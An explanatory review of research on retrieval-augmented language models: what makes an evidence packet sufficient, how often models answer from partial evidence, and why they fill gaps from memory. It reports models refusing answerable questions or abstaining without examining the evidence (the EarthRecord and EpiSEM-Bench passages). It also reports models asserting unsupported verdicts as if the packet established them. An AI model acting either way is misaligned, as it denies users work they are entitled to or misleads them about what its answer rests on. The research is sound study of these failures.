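# Language models confined to retrieved evidence: recognising insufficient evidence and searching again

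## What does it mean for retrieved evidence to be sufficient?

Without retrieval, a language model answers from parametric knowledge, which is what training left in its weights. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) identifies two gaps in that knowledge: it stops at the date when training stopped, and it leaves out information that owners keep private. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fills such gaps by fetching passages from a collection, such as Wikipedia, a company's files or the web, and giving them to the model together with the question.

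A RAG system works in four steps. First, a person or program submits a query, which may be a question to answer or a claim to check. A search program called the retriever then ranks the passages in the collection by the words they share with the query (sparse retrieval), by how close their numerical representations are to the query's (dense retrieval), or by both (hybrid retrieval). The system keeps the top few passages as the evidence packet. Finally, the model reads the query and the packet and returns an answer or, for a claim, a verdict of supported, refuted, or not enough information (NEI).

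The packet is usually small. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) studied a fact-checker in which each search returns at most 40 candidate passages and the packet holds at most eight passages and 16,000 characters. The search can therefore find a passage that never reaches the model. The retriever also gives no warning when the collection lacks the answer. Chen and colleagues note that a semantic search always returns its top-ranked passages, however poor they are, unlike a web cache, which reports a miss when a page is absent.

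### Confinement to the packet

A model keeps its parametric knowledge while it reads, so its answer can draw on the retrieved evidence, on memory, or on a mixture that is hard to separate afterwards. Confinement is the rule that an answer may rely only on the retrieved evidence. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) applied this rule to people in *FEVER*. They had annotators judge claims against Wikipedia by considering what they would have strong reason to believe if they had only the sentences they had selected, so the annotators' other knowledge of the world did not count.

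*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) turned the same rule into a test. One annotator researched a claim on the web, wrote questions and answers with sources, and gave a verdict. A second annotator, who saw only the claim with those questions and answers, gave another verdict. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated the work, and the team discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed. About a quarter of the claims in the finished dataset had gone through this second round. Some of the disagreements may have had other causes, but the figure suggests that people who have researched a claim easily overestimate how complete their written evidence is.

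Confinement is useful in practice because a reader can audit a verdict that rests on eight passages but not one that rests on model weights. Citations are also useful only if the cited passage supports the point. In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues studied, a program checks the model's answer and keeps a verdict of supported or refuted only if the model marked at least one passage as pointing the same way. Otherwise, the program replaces the verdict with NEI.

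Other users work with a closed collection, such as a case file or a firm's contracts, where an answer from outside would be irrelevant even if it were true. Researchers also use closed collections. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced live web search with a fixed set of documents because the web changes between experiments and because a commercial search service makes it hard to tell how much the retriever contributed to a result.

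### A claim that needs three passages

Pavlíček and colleagues constructed a small example that shows what completeness requires. Three passages together establish the claim *The founder of Acme was born in France*: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France.

| Packet | What the packet establishes | What is missing | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three passages | Acme's founder was born in a French city | Nothing | Supported |
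| Without "Mira founded Acme" | Mira was born in France | Who founded Acme | NEI |
| Without "Mira was born in Alder" | Mira founded Acme, and Alder is in France | Where Mira was born | NEI |
| Without "Alder is a city in France" | Acme's founder was born in Alder | Which country Alder is in | NEI |

The last row is the most likely to mislead a model, because the claim sounds right and most of the chain is there. A model that associates the name Alder with somewhere in France may supply the final fact from memory without any sign of doing so. A search for the claim may well miss the passage containing that fact, since the only content word they share is the name of the country.

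Removing support for a claim does not refute it, so none of the removals makes *refuted* the right verdict. For that verdict, the packet would have to contain a passage that rules out France, such as one that places Alder in Belgium.

### The definition of sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency for a question *Q* and a context *C*, which here means the packet. *C* is sufficient for *Q* exactly when there is some answer *A′* that is plausible for *Q* given the information in *C*.

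An answer is "plausible" here if it is of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. That condition alone would be far too weak, because any context that mentions a city would offer a possible birthplace. The plainer wording that accompanies the definition also requires a sufficient context to contain everything necessary for a definitive answer. A context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question requires specialised knowledge that the context does not supply.

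Some questions take several steps, which researchers call hops. To answer them, the reader may combine facts from the context but may not invent the links between them. For example, a context that includes only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born. The context is sufficient if it also includes the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

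Joren and colleagues treat an ambiguous question differently from an ambiguous context. Suppose the question is which sport Mia plays, and the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. The question is ambiguous, but they count the context as sufficient because it gives an answer for either Mia. Now suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context says only that he lives in Paris. This context is insufficient because Paris could be the city in France or the one in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient. The Acme packet without its passage on Alder resembles Ali's case because it gives a place name but no country.

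The train makes France almost certain, which Joren and colleagues accept as sufficient. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also allow annotators to infer more than the evidence states. Given a claim that half of a group was vaccinated by 1 February and evidence that 33% were vaccinated on 31 January, an annotator may argue that such a jump in one day is unlikely. Even the full Acme packet is sufficient only under the small assumptions that both passages about Mira concern the same person and that Acme had one founder. Sufficiency therefore always depends on a standard of inference, and two careful readers with different standards can disagree about the same packet.

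Sufficiency also differs from entailment, which is a relation between a context and a particular answer. Testing sufficiency requires only the question and the context, so a live system can do it without an answer key. A context that entails an answer is also sufficient, but a sufficient context may not entail the answer in the key, because the key may be wrong or may concern a different person of the same name. Because sufficiency does not depend on knowing the correct answer, a sufficient context can also lead to a false one. If a mistaken passage puts Alder in Belgium, the packet is sufficient, but the verdict it establishes is wrong.

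Claim-checking starts from a candidate answer, so it needs more than a yes-or-no judgement of sufficiency. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) calls an answer supported if the evidence entails its central content, refuted if the evidence contradicts a central part of it, and insufficiently evidenced otherwise. If we turn the Acme claim into a question (was the founder born in France?), a packet that either supports or refutes the claim is sufficient in Joren and colleagues' sense.

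### Relevance, and four ways to fall short

Retrievers rank passages largely by relevance, which concerns what a passage is about. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen and colleagues use the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth, 1969. If a passage about an award the film won in 2019 replaces the second, both passages are still relevant and they still include a year, but not the year the director was born.

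They also tested how well relevance predicts sufficiency. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, they counted how many of a question's words appear in the passage. That count ranked an answerable question above an unrelated one in 99.3% of pairs. When the other question was an unanswerable one that annotators had written about the same passage, the count ranked the answerable question higher in only 57.3% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Word overlap is a crude measure of relevance, and a better ranker would do somewhat better, but the drop shows that we should expect errors when a packet is on the right subject but lacks the answer.

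Packets can be insufficient in several ways that are easy to confuse. A packet has no evidence if it is empty or its passages are about something else. A packet can also be on topic but contain none of the needed facts. For example, passages about Acme's sales in France and its founder's retirement mention Acme, the founder and France, but contain no part of the chain from founder to birthplace to country. Partial evidence includes some but not all of the needed facts, as in each of the two-passage Acme packets. Evidence can also conflict even when no needed fact is missing, as when a packet contains all three Acme passages and another that gives Mira's birthplace as Turin.

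If the retrieved evidence is empty, off-target or partial, the right verdict is "not enough information" (NEI). Conflicting evidence is harder to classify. Joren and colleagues treat a contradictory context as insufficient, and *SURE-RAG* does the same with unresolved conflict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave conflicting evidence its own label because real sources can legitimately disagree. Their label also covers cherry-picking, where a claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out context. FEVER has no such label, so Pavlíček and colleagues score a verdict of conflicting evidence as NEI on that dataset.

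These distinctions matter when training or testing a system. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, point out that a model can learn to recognise an empty packet without learning to recognise an incomplete one, although both carry the same label. Even people find the finer distinctions hard to draw. Two annotators in that study agreed about 95% of the time on whether the evidence was truly insufficient, but only 55% of the time on the kind of insufficiency.

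### Why sufficiency belongs to the whole packet

The three Acme passages together establish the claim, but no one or two of them would be enough. A system therefore cannot judge sufficiency by scoring each passage separately and adding the scores. If it summed relevance grades, for example, replacing the short passage on Alder with a long profile of Mira's career at Acme could raise the total while making the packet insufficient. Adding a passage can also turn a sufficient packet into a conflicting one, as the passage about Turin does, even though every earlier passage is still there.

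In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu and colleagues explain how the usual ways of pooling passage scores fail. Taking the highest score can let one passage that looks supportive hide a missing step, while averaging dilutes a decisive refutation among neutral passages. Pavlíček and colleagues found a related problem in two cases from their own experiments, where a pair of passages supported a claim only jointly. The model reasonably rated each passage as partial support, but the checking program required at least one passage with full support, so both times it replaced a correct verdict with "not enough information" (NEI).

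Checking for complete sets of evidence avoids that problem. Where annotators have recorded which sets of sentences settle a claim, Pavlíček and colleagues count the evidence as complete if the packet contains every sentence in at least one set. The Acme claim has one such set of three sentences, so a packet with only two of them scores zero.

The test can give the wrong result when the annotators' records are incomplete. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators recheck 1% of FEVER, searching all of Wikipedia for usable evidence, and the regular annotators had found about 72% of what the experts found. A packet can therefore fail the test even though it contains sufficient evidence, because nobody recorded that evidence.

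How much this matters depends on the claim. About 17% of FEVER claims need more than one sentence of evidence, so a single good passage is enough for most of them. For harder cases, *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) divides the number of required passages by the number that connect directly to the query. The Acme claim has a ratio of 3 if only the passage about Acme's founding counts as directly connected. In experiments on multi-hop questions, the benefit of scoring passages as a set rather than one at a time tended to grow with this ratio.

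### Unsupported claims and false claims

NEI describes how a claim relates to a packet, so the same claim can deserve different verdicts on different packets. A claim labelled NEI may be true or false. Thorne and colleagues advised NEI for the claim *Shakira is Canadian* when the evidence is a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. Many readers would call the claim refuted, but a person can hold two citizenships, so the sentence does not show that the claim is false, though it may well be. Thorne and colleagues wanted something more explicit, such as a refusal of Canadian citizenship, before an annotator chose *refuted*.

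A speculative verdict, one that the packet does not establish, can likewise be true by luck. If a model is given the Acme packet without the passage on Alder and answers *supported*, its verdict is speculative even if Alder is in France and the verdict is therefore true. Joren and colleagues sorted cases in which models answered correctly from insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the United States has a total eclipse this year, which a guess has an even chance of getting right. Others offered a short list of options or depended on a fact that the model could recall from training.

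Sometimes the supplied passages let a model find the answer without doing all the intended reasoning. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) describes a question that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The model is meant to identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut first. But the passages mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so the model can pick the right title without working out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

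Comparing answers with an answer key cannot separate these lucky verdicts from well-founded ones, and it can penalise the right behaviour. FEVER's annotators used the NEI label only when nothing in Wikipedia would settle the claim, but the model sees only a packet. If the Acme claim were in FEVER and all three passages were in Wikipedia, its label would be *supported*. A model that received only two of the passages and correctly returned NEI would be marked wrong, while one that guessed *supported* would be marked right. FEVER's stricter score gives credit for *supported* only if the system also returns a complete set of evidence sentences. This removes the reward for guessing, but a correct NEI is still marked wrong.

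### Five datasets

Experiments on incomplete evidence draw repeatedly on the same few datasets:

- FEVER, from Thorne and colleagues, has 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences, often altering the meaning, and labelled as supported, refuted or NEI.
- AVeriTeC, from Schlichtkrull and colleagues, has 4,568 real-world claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, with evidence from the web in the form of questions and answers.
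- HotpotQA has questions that mostly take two steps; in the version that *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) describes, each comes with ten passages, two of which hold the supporting facts.
- MuSiQue, from Trivedi and colleagues, has about 25,000 questions of two to four steps, and a fuller version pairs them with unanswerable twins, which the builders made by removing supporting paragraphs.
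- BrowseComp-Plus, from Chen and colleagues, has 830 hard research questions over a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, in which human-verified evidence sits among many distracting near-matches.

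## How often do models answer when the evidence is incomplete?

In 2024, Joren and colleagues found that when the packet was insufficient, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and FreshQA, whose questions have answers that change over time. Language models labelled each packet as sufficient or insufficient and each response as correct, wrong or an abstention. Insufficient packets were common, making up 55.4% of those for MuSiQue, even though that dataset supplies its own passages.

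The models also abstained less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. These rates cover all the questions, including those whose retrieved text contained the answer, where abstention should fall, so we can't tell from them how many of the new answers lacked support. On FreshQA, for instance, Gemini declined every question without retrieval, and 77.4% of the retrieved texts it then received were sufficient to answer the question.

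Models did better on a smaller test in the same work. People labelled 115 difficult question-packet pairs and judged 45.2% of the packets insufficient. On those, abstention was the most common response for every model, ranging from 50.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 73.1% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Wrong answers ranged from 15.4% for GPT-4o to 40.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates are rough because they are based on only about 52 packets, but they show that how often models abstain rather than answer wrongly depends a good deal on the questions.

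### Commitment on partial packets

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, varied the packet while keeping the question the same. They used four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5 35B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model first answered the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions without any evidence, and the experiment kept the questions that it got wrong. That left 709 different questions across the four models. For each one, the researchers built up to four packets:

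- No evidence.
- Neutral evidence, from documents on the topic that contain neither the right answer nor the model's earlier wrong one.
- Partial evidence, from documents that annotators had marked as evidence but that do not contain the answer, padded with neutral text.
- Complete evidence, from all the marked documents, including at least one that contains the answer.

The neutral and partial packets were within 10% of the length of the complete one, so length can't explain the results. The model was instructed to give a concise answer or state that it could not determine one. A response counted as committed if it gave a single definite answer, whether right or wrong.

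| Model | Committed, no evidence | Committed, neutral | Committed, partial | Committed, complete | Abstained, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss | 68.7% | 67.0% | 77.8% | 97.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 83.6% | 44.1% | 63.1% | 97.9% | 27.9% |
| Gemma | 90.5% | 41.8% | 57.0% | 98.7% | 42.6% |

Nemotron almost always answered, whatever evidence it was given. The other three models answered less often when the evidence was incomplete than when it was complete, but each still answered on more than half of the partial packets. All four answered more often on partial packets than on neutral ones. The difference was 19.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5, 15.2 for Gemma and 10.8 for gpt-oss. It was small for Nemotron, which already answered on nearly all the neutral packets.

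Some of the rise in commitment from neutral to partial packets may be justified, because correct inferences also count as commitments. A partial packet lacks the exact words of the answer, but a reader may still be able to infer it. The two columns also cover slightly different sets of questions, because some questions had no documents from which to build a partial packet.

Pagadala and colleagues asked the model each question in four ways. One included no suggested answer, and the other three presented the model's own earlier wrong answer as a hedged guess, a confident answer or a claim that the user insisted on. The table pools all four versions, except in the no-evidence column, which omits the one without a suggestion. That column is a poor baseline, both because of this omission and because the experiment kept only questions that the model had been willing to answer without evidence.

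These suggestions raised abstention in some cases and lowered it in others. Gemma abstained on about 71% of neutral packets when nobody suggested an answer, but a confident suggestion lowered that rate by 31.9 points. For gpt-oss, an insistent user raised abstention on partial packets by 38.0 points, perhaps because the model was declining to confirm the user's claim. We calculate from the published rates that gpt-oss abstained on at most about 15% of partial packets when it saw no suggestion, compared with 21.2% in the table. The pooled figures therefore make gpt-oss look more cautious than it is when a user simply asks a question.

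### Evidence that names only the category

A narrower experiment gives firmer evidence that partial information itself makes models more likely to answer. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models medical questions, such as which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The answer in their database is familial hyperlipidemia, but a passage may say only that the drug treats hyperlipidemia, the broader family of diseases. Such a passage rules out most diseases but doesn't identify the specific one. The models chose between five diseases and "Not enough information to tell".

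Silent passages discuss the drug but name neither the disease nor its family. Qwen2.5 7B declined 83.8% of questions with silent passages and 55.3% with passages that named the family. The rate fell from 75.0% to 43.3% for Granite 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 18.1% for OLMo 2 7B. The two groups contained different questions, so the researchers also measured how much each passage changed the model's response from the one it gave with no passage. On that measure, naming the family reduced abstention by 13.8 points relative to a silent passage.

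They then made two edited versions of the passages for 130 questions where the text did name the disease. One version replaced the disease's name with that of its disease family, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Abstention was 17.4 points lower with the family name than with the deletion. The question and the options stayed the same, so the difference must come from the edit.

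About half of the extra answers were wrong. When the models answered from passages that named only the disease's family, they were right 45–59% of the time, compared with 84–95% when the passage named the disease itself. Guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time, so naming the family helped, but not enough to justify a definite answer.

### Irrelevant packets and related packets

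Models decline to answer far more reliably when the retrieved documents are plainly irrelevant than when they are relevant but incomplete. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) reports a test in which each question came with five irrelevant documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B recognised more than 99% of the questions as unanswerable, and GPT-5 nano recognised 94%.

The same three models did worse when the passages were related to the question. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) used a snapshot of a wiki about the video game Minecraft from 31 March 2025 and asked 300 questions about features that came later. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The retriever returned pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but the wiki had no page on copper horse armor until July 2025. Given five related passages,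 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly abstained on 77.7% of the questions, Gemma 4 31B on 83.3% and GPT-5 nano on 59.0%.

Pagadala and colleagues also tested Gemma 4 31B, so we can roughly compare its results across three kinds of packet. It abstained on more than 99% of irrelevant packets, 83% of related ones and 43% of partial ones. The questions, instructions and scoring also differed, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the packets, but the order matches what we would expect from the experiment with disease families. A developer who tests a system only with irrelevant passages is likely to overestimate how well it will handle partial ones.

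Thakur and colleagues also counted unsupported denials that something exists, which are easy to mistake for caution. When asked about copper horse armor, for example, Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and would therefore provide no armor points. The passages didn't mention the item, but they gave no evidence that it didn't exist. Such denials made up 13.8% of responses to the unanswerable questions after retrieval. In fact-checking terms, they amount to a verdict of *refuted* when the correct verdict is *not enough information* (NEI).

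Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, retrieval raised the average rate of correct abstention on the Minecraft questions from 17.1% to 56.4%, whereas Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models abstain less. These results don't necessarily conflict, because none of the Minecraft packets contained the answer and many of Joren and colleagues' packets did. In the medical experiment, a passage that lacked the answer raised abstention by 28.5 points compared with no passage, and naming the disease family removed about half of that increase. On-topic text that lacks the answer often makes models more cautious, but less so when it supplies part of the answer.

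### Refusing questions that the model can answer

Cautious models can also refuse questions they could answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models refuse the right questions. They used simple factual questions that a single passage can answer. They first sampled answers without any passages to find out which questions each model could already answer, then supplied different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages.

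They measured refusals and also calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Their measure of calibration was the Brier score: the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. The results for Qwen2.5 7B were:

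| Packet | Correct answers and proper refusals | All questions refused | Known questions refused | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 42.7% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.245 |
| Ten irrelevant passages | 29.0% | 36.3% | 35.5% | 0.325 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 86.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.079 |

When given ten irrelevant passages, Qwen refused to answer more than a third of the questions that it could answer from memory. Its refusals were about as accurate as refusing at random, since only 50.5% of them were on questions it did not know, and the published figures imply that it did not know about half of the test questions.

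One relevant passage among nine irrelevant ones ended the refusals and greatly improved calibration. A Llama model's calibration followed a similar pattern on English questions. Its Brier score, calculated on answers alone, was 0.127 with no passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages and 0.026 when one of the ten was relevant. These models can evidently tell a useful passage from a useless one. But the experiment did not test partial evidence, because each question needed only one fact.

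Training a model to refuse did not reliably help it refuse the right questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. When given ten irrelevant passages, the trained model refused 67.8% of the questions it knew the answers to, up from 35.5% before training. Another version, trained on examples that included irrelevant passages, lowered that rate to 27.0% and raised the share of correct answers and proper refusals from 29.0% to 62.0%. When a relevant passage was present, however, this version refused 17.1% of the questions it knew, while the untrained model refused none.

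Thakur and colleagues found the same trade-off in Trust-Align 3B, which its developers had trained to abstain. It abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Whether a refusal counts as a mistake depends on what the system is for. Zhou and colleagues expect a model to answer from memory when the passages are useless, so they count it as an error when the model refuses a question whose answer it knows. Under the confinement rule, Qwen should have refused every question that came with irrelevant passages, so its mistakes were the answers it gave.

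### Correct answers from insufficient packets

The same ambiguity affects the best evidence in the models' favour. Joren and colleagues report that leading models answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the context was insufficient. On MuSiQue questions with insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 49.5% correctly and Gemma 2 27B only 10.1%. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 83.4% correctly when the context was sufficient.

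Some correct answers are lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions or short lists of options. In other cases the context supplies some steps and the model fills in the rest. One question asks who originally voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context includes a description of a video game of that name and the fact that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but nothing that connects the two. The model has to infer from the title that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series, which most readers would do without noticing.

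A harder question asks which role an actress who starred in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context lists actresses but not their roles, so the model must recall the role from training. Joren and colleagues also found ambiguous questions where the model happened to choose the intended reading, and questions that required cross-referencing several long lists. Some cases arose only because a model mislabelled the packet or misgraded the answer.

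The researchers believe that recall explains most of the correct answers, since the models got many of the same questions right without any passages. But models still gave correct answers from insufficient context after the researchers removed the questions that the models could answer from memory alone. Incomplete passages can evidently help a model recall relevant information or narrow the options enough for a good guess.

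Abstaining whenever a packet is insufficient would discard many correct responses, which is a reason not to do it if someone mainly wants true answers. Someone who needs every answer to rest on the packet would regard those responses as guesses that happened to be true. The example about Mickey's game is less clear-cut, because a reader with a looser standard of inference might call that packet sufficient.

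Ordinary accuracy scores reward guessing because a correct answer earns one point, while errors and abstentions both earn nothing. If each error instead loses *c* points, a model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points from answering and zero from abstaining. Answering therefore scores better on average when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a one-point penalty, the break-even probability is 50%, almost exactly Gemini's success rate on the insufficient MuSiQue packets, so on average Gemini would have gained nothing by abstaining on them. With a three-point penalty, the break-even probability rises to 75%.

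An evaluator measuring speculative verdicts has to count every definite answer given on an insufficient packet, including the correct ones. Pagadala and colleagues' commitment rate comes close, but it also counts answers on partial packets that allow a sound inference.

### Does the problem shrink as models improve?

Among the models that researchers have compared directly, larger and newer ones are not consistently better at declining to answer when the evidence is incomplete. In the medical experiment by Rayeed and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B declined 9.8% of questions when the passage named only the disease family. The 7B version declined 55.3%, and the 14B version only slightly more, at 58.6%. Thakur and colleagues found that correct abstention was not significantly related to size among 20 open-weight models, or to release date among all 27 models. Larger models did answer the answerable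 questions more accurately.

Individual models differed widely. After retrieval, GPT-5 mini correctly abstained on 70.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions and Gemini 3 Flash on 71.3%. GPT-4.1 mini did so on 33.0%, and Qwen3-Next 80B, one of the newer models, on only 13.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off had the highest rate, 87.7%, but it also declined to answer about a fifth of the answerable questions. None of the 27 models was among the strongest of late 2026, so the comparison doesn't establish how those models behave.

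Earlier flagship models struggled most when the evidence was spread over several documents. In *RefusalBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy on single-document tasks, at 73.0%, but its accuracy fell to 36.1% on multi-document tasks, where the best model reached 47.4%. GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the cases it should have refused on single-document tasks, but wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was also strong at abstaining, but had the highest rate of unnecessary abstention, at 25.9% compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

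Current frontier models seem to do better when abstaining is an explicit option. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about land change from satellite images. Every answer field accepted "insufficient evidence", and for 12 questions that was the right response. Over 36 runs on those questions, GPT-6 Astra abstained every time and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained 35 times. Ten models abstained at least 30 times, but Kimi K2.5 did so only 20 times and Gemini 3 Flash five times. Gemini 3 Flash had done well on the Minecraft questions, so a model that recognises one kind of missing evidence may not recognise another.

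The high scores did not always reflect good judgement about the evidence. GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8% of runs on answerable questions that required agents to recognise something in the images. It often stopped after two tool calls, and usually without opening an image. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in only 4.2% of its runs on the same questions, so it came closer to separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, though 12 unanswerable questions are too few to establish a general ranking.

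Even strong models answer without evidence less often when they can say that the data are insufficient. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, analysed biological data from which the researchers had removed the evidence for the answer. The models still earned credit for the original answer 77% of the time. This fell to 31% when each question included an option stating that the data were insufficient. The question format therefore accounted for much of the apparent overconfidence, but not all of it.

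A model can also abstain often largely regardless of whether it can answer the question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice science questions without any passages. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. The questions tested memory rather than the reading of retrieved evidence, but the results show why an abstention rate means little unless we also know how often the model declines questions it could answer.

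In *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), excessive caution had become a more common failure than acting too early. Agents had to decide whether to carry out a task when a critical fact was missing. Each task had two versions, one in which the missing fact would forbid the action and one in which it would permit it. When the fact would forbid the action, GPT-6 Luna acted too early in 0.7% of cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 7.0%. When the fact would permit it, GPT-6 Luna properly completed only 38.7% of the tasks and Claude Haiku 5.5 only 47.2%, even though both could look up the missing fact.

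## Why do models treat incomplete evidence as sufficient?

A model that answers from partial evidence may be supplying the missing fact from memory, following a misleading cue learned from its training examples, or guessing because training rewarded guesses. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same answer. There is causal evidence for the last two, because researchers have deliberately produced the failure by changing a model's training examples, and have raised and lowered abstention by changing its rewards. The memory explanation is still an interpretation, because the main experiment behind it did not control what the models knew.

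### Filling the gap from memory

Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGROUND*, tested whether models can tell when several pieces of evidence jointly establish a statement. They collected 1,625 true statements, each with the set of facts that establishes it. Some came from EntailmentBank, a dataset of simple science facts, and others from WiCE, which links claims to Wikipedia evidence. The rest were questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue that a language model had rewritten, with their answers, as statements. A verifier saw each statement with one of four kinds of evidence:

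- Complete evidence, which was the full set of needed facts.
- Redundant evidence, which added distracting facts to the full set.
- Incomplete evidence, which was a random part of the full set.
- Uninformative evidence, which included distracting facts and lacked at least one needed fact.

The verifier had to say whether the evidence entailed the statement, so random guessing would be right half the time. The prompt told language models to decide "based solely on" the evidence. The table gives the accuracy of these models, and of a much smaller model trained specifically to judge whether one text follows from another, on two of the datasets.

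| Verifier | EntailmentBank, complete | EntailmentBank, incomplete | MuSiQue, complete | MuSiQue, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7% | 16.8% | 47.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 34.4% | 48.0% | 84.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 67.9% | 31.4% | 98.4% |
| Dedicated entailment model | 76.8% | 83.5% | 43.6% | 98.0% |

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o did far worse than chance on incomplete science evidence, while the dedicated model did well. Redundant evidence caused little trouble; GPT-4o was right on 97.1% of the redundant EntailmentBank sets.

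One of the statements was that the northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer. It follows from three facts: the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of Earth, a hemisphere of Earth is a place, and a place has the most sunlight when it is in summer. The incomplete set contained only the first fact, which doesn't mention sunlight or summer. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B still judged that it entailed the statement, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a dedicated entailment model did not.

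Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models fill gaps in incomplete evidence with facts learned in training. On this account, a model reads that the northern hemisphere is part of Earth, adds from training that summer is sunny, and treats both facts as if they came from the packet. The same process would lead a model to return *supported* for the Acme packet without its passage on Alder, if the model associated Alder with France.

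Readers are allowed to supply common knowledge, such as the fact that a hemisphere is a place. If the random selection had removed only that fact, most people would call the remaining evidence sufficient, but the benchmark would still label it incomplete. Three of the six ways to keep one or two of the three facts retain the one about summer sunlight, and a lenient reader might accept any of those. We can't tell from one example how common such cases are, but they must account for some of the apparent errors. GPT-4o's 34.4% is therefore better read as its agreement with a strict standard than as the share of packets it judged sensibly.

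The objection is weaker for the set the models were given. The missing rule about summer is also common knowledge, but a reader who supplies it would accept the statement without any evidence. Claude 3 Sonnet even accepted a set of three facts about word meanings, such as that sunshine means sunlight. Whatever standard of inference we choose, confining a model to the evidence must at least require that the evidence contribute to the verdict.

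The results on MuSiQue seem to support the explanation that models fill in missing facts from memory. Its statements concern more obscure facts, such as the year in which the makers of certain cars opened American assembly plants, so a model is less likely to know the missing one. The same models correctly rejected more than 84% of the incomplete evidence sets. But they also rejected about half of the complete sets, so they may have been more reluctant to accept any set, complete or not.

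Comparing how often GPT-4o accepted complete and incomplete sets separates its sensitivity to missing evidence from its general tendency to accept statements. On EntailmentBank it accepted 97.4% of the complete sets and 65.6% of the incomplete ones, a difference of 31.8 percentage points. On MuSiQue it accepted 48.0% and 15.8%, a difference of 32.2 points. Removing evidence therefore lowered acceptance by about the same amount on both datasets, but GPT-4o accepted both kinds of set much less often on MuSiQue. Claude 3 Sonnet was more sensitive to missing evidence on MuSiQue, where the difference was 34.2 points, than on EntailmentBank, where it was 16.5.

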